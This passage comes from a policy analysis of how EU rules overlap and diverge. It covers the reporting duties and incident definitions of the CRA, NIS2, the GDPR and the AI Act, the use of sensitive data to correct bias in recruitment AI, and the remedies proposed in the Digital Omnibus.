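The deadlines can start at different times. The CRA's 24 hours start when the company becomes aware that someone has exploited the flaw, and the GDPR's 72 hours when it becomes aware of a personal data breach. Engineers might confirm the attack on Monday and discover only on Wednesday that footage is missing. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, the Commission considers a company aware under the CRA once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guide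 adds that ENISA's platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so companies need their own records to show that they reported on time.

The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). It continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, although the duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. The company may therefore have to report a flaw in an old camera model that the CRA doesn't require it to repair.

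According to the official text of the CRA on EUR-Lex, the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within fourteen days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available. Ruohonen and Timmers give the deadline as two weeks, and the crisis paper by Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti gives it as fourteen days, but neither mentions this starting point. If the camera maker has no fix or mitigating measure for two months, its final report is due about two and a half months after the discovery.

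#### "Severe" and "significant" incidents

The CRA also requires manufacturers to report "severe" incidents, while NIS2 refers to "significant" ones. Under Article 14(5) of the CRA, an incident is severe if it harms or could harm a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it has put or could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems. Under Article 23(3) of NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

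The CRA's test therefore mainly concerns the product, while the NIS2 test concerns the organisation and the damage. If ransomware stops the camera maker's deliveries for a week but never reaches the cameras or their software, the incident is probably significant under NIS2 but not severe under the CRA. If an attacker inserts malicious code into the next camera update and the company removes it just before release, the incident is severe under the CRA because the code could have reached customers. Whether it is also significant under NIS2 depends on how much damage it could have done.

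The stolen footage shows that the CRA's own categories are not entirely clear. Recital 68, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), describes severe incidents as attacks on a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance processes. On that reading, the theft of the footage is only an exploited vulnerability, but the wording of Article 14(5) is broad enough to cover it as a severe incident too. A cautious company might report the theft under both headings and then have two final reports due on different dates.

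Ruohonen's papers cite different sources for the definition of a severe incident. The mapping and the crisis paper cite Article 14(5) of the CRA, which is correct. Ruohonen and Timmers cite Article 6(6) of NIS2, which defines an ordinary incident and sets no threshold of seriousness. A manufacturer that relied on that definition would report far too many incidents. Ruohonen and Timmers do say that the line between severe and significant incidents remains unclear.

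### What industry and other researchers say

Companies complained about overlaps before the CRA became law. Ruohonen analysed their consultation responses in *An Empirical Analysis of Policy Consultations on the European Union's Cyber Security Laws*, a chapter in *Cybersecurity Policy in the European Union*, edited by Amoretti, Busetti and colleagues. According to the risk study's summary of the chapter, stakeholders pointed to many overlaps between the CRA and other laws. They also warned that companies selling to the general market would struggle to analyse risks without knowing how customers would use their products. The camera maker, for instance, can't know whether a customer will point its camera at a garden shed or a baby's cot. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, so their complaints are better evidence of where laws overlap than of how much the overlaps cost them.

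The crisis paper repeats the related criticism that the laws' reporting duties aren't synchronised. Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti presume that a CSIRT or ENISA would have to pass a manufacturer's CRA report on to hospitals and other NIS2 organisations that use the manufacturer's products, and wonder how this would work. The gap is smaller than they suggest, because Article 14(8) of the CRA requires the manufacturer to inform affected users itself.

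*Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross-regulation in EU legislation* (Canavese, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because Ruohonen wasn't involved. It examines the CRA, NIS2, the Cybersecurity Act, the AI Act and the Radio Equipment Directive, an older law on wireless products, and applies them to a power plant, a drone delivery service and a hospital's diagnostic software. It leaves out the GDPR and CER, so only three of its five laws are also in Ruohonen's risk study.

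The two teams largely agree on the laws that both cover. Canavese and colleagues find that NIS2 and the CRA both deal with access control, data protection, supply chains and vulnerabilities, but that NIS2 regulates organisations and the CRA regulates products. The two laws complement each other in the power plant, where NIS2 requires the operator to manage the security of its suppliers and the CRA makes those suppliers responsible for the security of their equipment.

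Their main addition is that a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can help a manufacturer show compliance with the CRA and the AI Act's security requirements, but not with the Radio Equipment Directive or NIS2. A company may therefore have to pay for several assessments of the same equipment. This overlap is more expensive than a repeated requirement because a company can't remove it by organising its own work better.

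Canavese and colleagues also make small mistakes about reporting. Their comparison lists ENISA as the recipient of NIS2 reports, although organisations report to a national CSIRT or competent authority. It shows no intermediate reports under the CRA, although Article 14(6) lets a CSIRT request them, and it too omits when the fourteen days start. A company with a day to send its first warning could easily make similar mistakes, since specialists made these with the texts in front of them.

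### No outright conflict so far

The findings fall into the four kinds of incoherence as follows.

| Kind | Findings |
|---|---|
| Overlap | Shared security requirements; several reports about one event; repeated certification |
| Differing definition | "Severe" and "significant" incidents; the meaning of impact; erasure from a device or from a company's records |
| Conflict | None |
| Gap | No stated level of acceptable risk; no CRA duty to repair unsupported products that still require reports |

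Neither Ruohonen's comparisons nor Canavese and colleagues' analysis shows an outright conflict. The tensions over logging and updates are design problems that have workable solutions. Having to file multiple reports is a burden, but a company can file all of them.

The absence of conflicts is only moderately reassuring, because neither of Ruohonen's studies was designed to find them. The mapping identified shared and new requirements, and the risk study classified each law separately without comparing individual provisions. Both used the EU texts, so neither could detect conflicts introduced by national versions of NIS2 or CER.

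One combination in the camera case comes fairly close. A CSIRT may delay telling its counterparts in other countries about the flaw because the details would help attackers. Article 14(8) still requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and a message to thousands of camera owners is unlikely to stay secret. The manufacturer can comply without explaining how the attack works, by telling customers to disconnect their cameras. But attackers would then know that the cameras have a flaw, while CSIRTs in other countries might still be waiting for the report.

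## The AI Act in this framework, and the proposed remedies

Ruohonen has barely applied his incoherence argument to AI. His 2024 paper doesn't analyse the AI Act. In the 2025 risk study, he and his colleagues leave out the two articles that connect the CRA with product safety law and the AI Act, "on purpose and without major consequences" for their questions. They mention the AI Act and the DSA's "systemic risks" only as further overlaps to study. Ruohonen doesn't seem to have published anything on reporting AI incidents, so applying his categories to that subject extends his work.

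Three laws use the term "systemic risk" for different things, which makes it a promising place to look for incoherence. In the CRA it refers to a vulnerability that threatens security across the EU's internal market. In the DSA it covers harms that very large platforms can cause to society, and in the AI Act it covers dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the AI Act's definition for covering only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. It also notes that the code of practice for these models omits discrimination from its list of specified systemic risks, though developers must still consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

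### Using sensitive data to correct bias

Ruohonen's fullest treatment of the AI Act is *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), a short paper on recruitment software, which the Act classes as high-risk. The paper starts from a conflict between the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to check for biases that may lead to discrimination, and the GDPR, which generally prohibits processing data about ethnicity, religion, health, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. To find out whether a tool rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority, for example, developers usually need to know which applicants belong to that minority.

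Other scholars had asked whether the GDPR needed a new exception for this purpose. Ruohonen concludes that the AI Act largely provides one. A developer must satisfy one of the GDPR's ten existing exceptions and also meet all six conditions in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as legislators adopted it in 2024:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy.
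- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or can access it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The developer's records explain why it needed the data.

The most suitable GDPR exception is the one for substantial public interest, which the AI Act's recitals refer to. Ruohonen then works through eight scenarios.

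| What the developer does | Ruohonen's assessment |
|---|---|
| Relies on applicants' consent | Probably unlawful, because job seekers can't refuse freely |
| Corrects a bias about age or gender | Probably lawful, since neither is "sensitive" data under the GDPR |
| Corrects an ethnic bias in the public interest | Probably lawful if the developer meets every condition |
| Reuses the data for marketing | Unlawful under both laws |
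| Shares the data with outside specialists | Unlawful under the AI Act, though the GDPR can allow sharing |
| Collects CVs and photographs from personal websites | Possibly unlawful, given the fines against the face recognition company Clearview AI |
| Collects sensitive data when synthetic or anonymised data would have worked | Unlawful, though this may only come to light later |
| Collects no sensitive data, but home addresses stand in for ethnicity | Discrimination is possible, and the right solution is unclear |

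The sharing scenario comes closest to his idea of incoherency. The laws don't conflict, because a developer can comply with both by keeping the data in-house. However, a small company without its own fairness specialists may then be unable to correct the bias properly.

The deletion rule also creates a difficulty because companies often retrain AI models after launch, and a bias could return once the data needed to detect it is gone. For the last scenario, Ruohonen suggests removing details such as names from applications. Studies have found that this reduces discrimination, especially early in recruitment, and it fits the GDPR's rule against collecting unnecessary data. But it leaves the employer less able to check whether discrimination has stopped.

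He also mentions that the prohibited grounds of discrimination differ between countries. Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France, for example, include trade union membership. A developer who tests only for the grounds in EU law could therefore miss one that matters in France. This is a horizontal incoherency in the terms of his incoherency paper, though here he calls it fragmentation.

All eight assessments concern hypothetical cases, and Ruohonen says it remains to be seen how courts and regulators will interpret the public interest. A later position paper he co-wrote, *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025), is more pessimistic and calls the combination of mandatory bias audits and GDPR restrictions a "legal conundrum". Its brief passage on the problem doesn't mention the AI Act's exception, so it gives no reason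 to abandon his earlier conclusion.

They do add a useful example from banking. A bank may lawfully use nationality to assess the risk of money laundering. If it passes the resulting score to a second AI system that decides on credit, nationality may influence that decision too. Each system could look acceptable when examined separately.

Even a developer with all the data it needs has to decide what counts as fair. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), which cites Ruohonen's paper, notes that the AI Act doesn't define bias and that some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 from another. A tool that selects exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes but selects the groups at different rates. To select both groups at the same rate, it would have to reject qualified people or accept unqualified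 ones. A developer could therefore choose whichever measure makes its tool look best.

Meding expects technical standards to help fill this gap. The European standard on managing bias was still a working draft in early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

The rules have also changed since Ruohonen wrote. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for some bias-detection work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's original proposal would have extended that basis to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that aren't high-risk, so an employer could itself have tested a tool for bias.

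### How the CRA and the AI Act share security rules

Some products come under both the CRA and the AI Act, and here the legislators planned for the overlap. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including against attacks specific to AI, such as planting false examples in training data. Article 12 of the CRA lets a manufacturer use its CRA compliance to satisfy the security requirement. To do this, the product and the manufacturer's procedures must meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the CRA declaration of conformity must show that the product achieves the level of security the AI Act requires. The manufacturer must still demonstrate accuracy and robustness separately.

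One assessment normally covers both the AI Act and the CRA, and it follows the AI Act's procedure. But if the CRA classes a product as important or critical and the AI Act would let the manufacturer do the assessment itself, the CRA's procedure applies to the security part. Without this exception, a manufacturer might avoid an outside audit simply because its product was also a high-risk AI system.

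Article 12 is a sensible way to deal with an overlap, but much depends on the standards that turn the two laws into practical tests. Nannini and colleagues describe separate standards programmes for the AI Act and the CRA. If the two sets of standards require different evidence of security, manufacturers may still have to do much of the work twice.

The CRA covers recruitment software that an employer installs on its own computers, but generally not a tool that works only as a website. The provider of the web version therefore can't use Article 12, even if the tool does the same job.

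### A recruitment tool that discriminates and leaks data

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority. The definition of a serious incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report, but 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

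Suppose that in 2028 a department store ranks job applicants with an online tool from a software company. On Monday 6 March the store discovers that the tool has been marking down people from districts where many ethnic minorities live, and that its chat assistant has been showing applicants other people's CVs, some of which contain health information.

| | Discrimination | Leaked CVs |
|---|---|---|
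| AI Act | The store immediately informs the software company, then the authority. The company reports by 21 March. | The same, if the leak amounts to a breach of the GDPR's rules |
| GDPR | No breach notification | The store notifies the data protection authority by 9 March, and tells applicants if the risk to them is high |
| Others involved | The market surveillance authority informs bodies that protect fundamental rights | The software company may also have to report under NIS2 |

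The store and the software company have to make difficult legal judgements within these deadlines. The tool's ranking might be only one of a manager's reasons for rejecting someone. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) says an AI system can cause harm indirectly and gives misclassification as an example of an incident or malfunction. But unequal results aren't always illegal, because EU law allows indirect discrimination that has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means. The leak doesn't automatically breach the GDPR's security rules either, because they require appropriate rather than perfect security.

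Article 73 is meant to limit duplicate reports. If a provider of certain high-risk systems already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, then under the AI Act it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A similar rule applies to medical devices. This wouldn't help the software company, because its case concerns fundamental rights. Its AI Act report on discrimination and the store's GDPR notification also aren't really duplicates, since they describe different harms to different authorities.

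A more serious tension is between repairing the tool and preserving evidence. The leak has to stop at once, but until the provider informs the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of what went wrong. The company can switch off the chat assistant, keep a copy and tell the authority before it makes repairs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes cryptographic records that would let investigators verify selected logs later. But investigators might need ethnicity data to prove discrimination, and these records can't replace it if the company has deleted it under the bias rules.

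The order of reporting is also questionable. The store must inform the software company before the authority, so the company can shape the first account of an incident that may be its own fault. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends informing both at the same time. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model that the AI Act treats as carrying systemic risk, the model's developer has separate obligations, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

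Cases that involve both AI and data protection law seem to be common. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and classed 219 of them as subject to the GDPR. In 77.1% of the incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system's release. This is weak evidence of how companies will comply, because the Act's high-risk duties hadn't started to apply.

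### Who proposes which remedy

Ruohonen's remedies are mostly suggestions for legislators, companies and researchers, while the Commission wants to change the laws.

| Remedy | Proposed by | Status in December 2026 | What it would mainly help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better coordination during law-making | Ruohonen | Suggestion | Differing definitions and future overlaps |
| Synchronised duties | Ruohonen, following other researchers | Suggestion | Differing definitions and deadlines |
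| One risk analysis for several laws | Ruohonen and colleagues | Companies can already do this | Overlap |
| More mapping studies and later evaluation | Ruohonen and colleagues | Some mapping done, evaluation mostly still to come | Finding problems of every kind |
| AI part of the Digital Omnibus | Commission | In force since 27 July 2026 | Timing and the use of data to correct bias |
| Single entry point for incident reports | Commission | Apparently still a proposal | Overlap |
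| Revised Cybersecurity Act | Commission | Apparently still a proposal | Overlap in certification |

In his review of research on NIS2, Ruohonen says that if critics are right about how serious fragmentation and duplication are, better coordination during policy-making could perhaps have prevented them. He also supports synchronising the reporting duties of NIS2 and the CRA as far as possible. This would be the most direct way to fix differing definitions, but legislators would have to reopen laws they negotiated separately. Synchronising everything may also be undesirable, because a vulnerability in a product and a breakdown at a hospital are different events.

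Ruohonen and colleagues' more practical recommendation is a single risk analysis for the overlapping requirements of the CRA, CER and NIS2. A company would then deal with the remaining requirements case by case. They also suggest considering the GDPR's and the CRA's security requirements together for products that process personal data.

This should also work for the AI Act, though they don't propose it. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the GDPR and the DSA use similar ideas. The recruitment company could therefore list its systems and threats once, but it would need separate assessments of impact, because a biased ranking can seriously harm applicants without causing the "loss or disruption" that counts under the CRA.

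The AI Act would also introduce the idea of acceptable remaining risk, which the risk study found missing from the five cyber security laws. Article 9 requires providers to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system to a level they judge acceptable, but it sets no numerical threshold. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further guidance and for attention to how the Act interacts with NIS2.

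#### What the Commission has changed and proposed

The Digital Omnibus has two main parts. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Two new prohibitions, and a deadline for marking AI-generated content from older systems, took effect on 2 December 2026.

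The delay also reduced a mismatch with the CRA. Under the old dates, the AI Act's security duties for recruitment tools would have started 16 months before the CRA's essential requirements, on which Article 12 relies, but now they will start nine days before them.

The other part of the Omnibus includes the single entry point, a system run by ENISA through which companies would submit incident reports. ENISA's system would pass them to the right authorities. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, the GDPR, CER and EU laws on finance and electronic identity, but not those under Article 73 of the AI Act. In the recruitment case, the store could use the entry point to report the leak, while the software company would have to report the discrimination elsewhere.

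A shared form would also leave each law's definitions in place, so companies would still have to work out which incidents they must report. It would put more sensitive information into a system run by ENISA, which some governments were reluctant to trust with vulnerability reports.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. The new version would give ENISA more tasks and let organisations certify their overall security as well as particular products. Such a certificate could help a company show that it complies with NIS2. Canavese and colleagues found that existing certificates don't do this. The change would reduce repeated assessments, but a security certificate wouldn't show that a recruitment tool treats people fairly.

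*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU Digital Legislative Framework*, an independent 2025 study by Graux and colleagues for the European Parliament, finds that the individual laws have reasonable aims but together create considerable complexity. One of its examples is the overlap between the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment and the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. A city council that uses a recruitment tool may need both, while a private department store usually needs only the GDPR one. The study recommends guidance and closer coordination first and more fundamental reform later. That order makes sense for impact assessments because a common template could remove much of the duplication without a new law.

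### Could simplification weaken protection?

Digital rights groups, including the network EDRi, objected to the Omnibus in late 2025 because they feared that "simplification" would remove safeguards. The delay to the high-risk rules partly supports their objection. Job applicants will not have the protection of the AI Act's requirements on bias until December 2027, although discrimination law and the GDPR already protect them.

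One reply is that legislators can simplify rules without weakening them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* looks for ways to do this, drawing on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, start-ups, associations and civil society groups. A study of that size can identify rules that people find confusing, but it can't show that changing them would do no harm.

The reply fits some proposals better than others. A single entry point would keep every duty to report and change only where the reports go. If GDPR notifications were limited to high-risk breaches, however, authorities would no longer hear about some breaches. The store would probably still have to report the leaked health information, but it might not have to report a leak in which the chat assistant revealed only a few applicants' names. The data protection authority could then miss an early sign that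 the tool was faulty.
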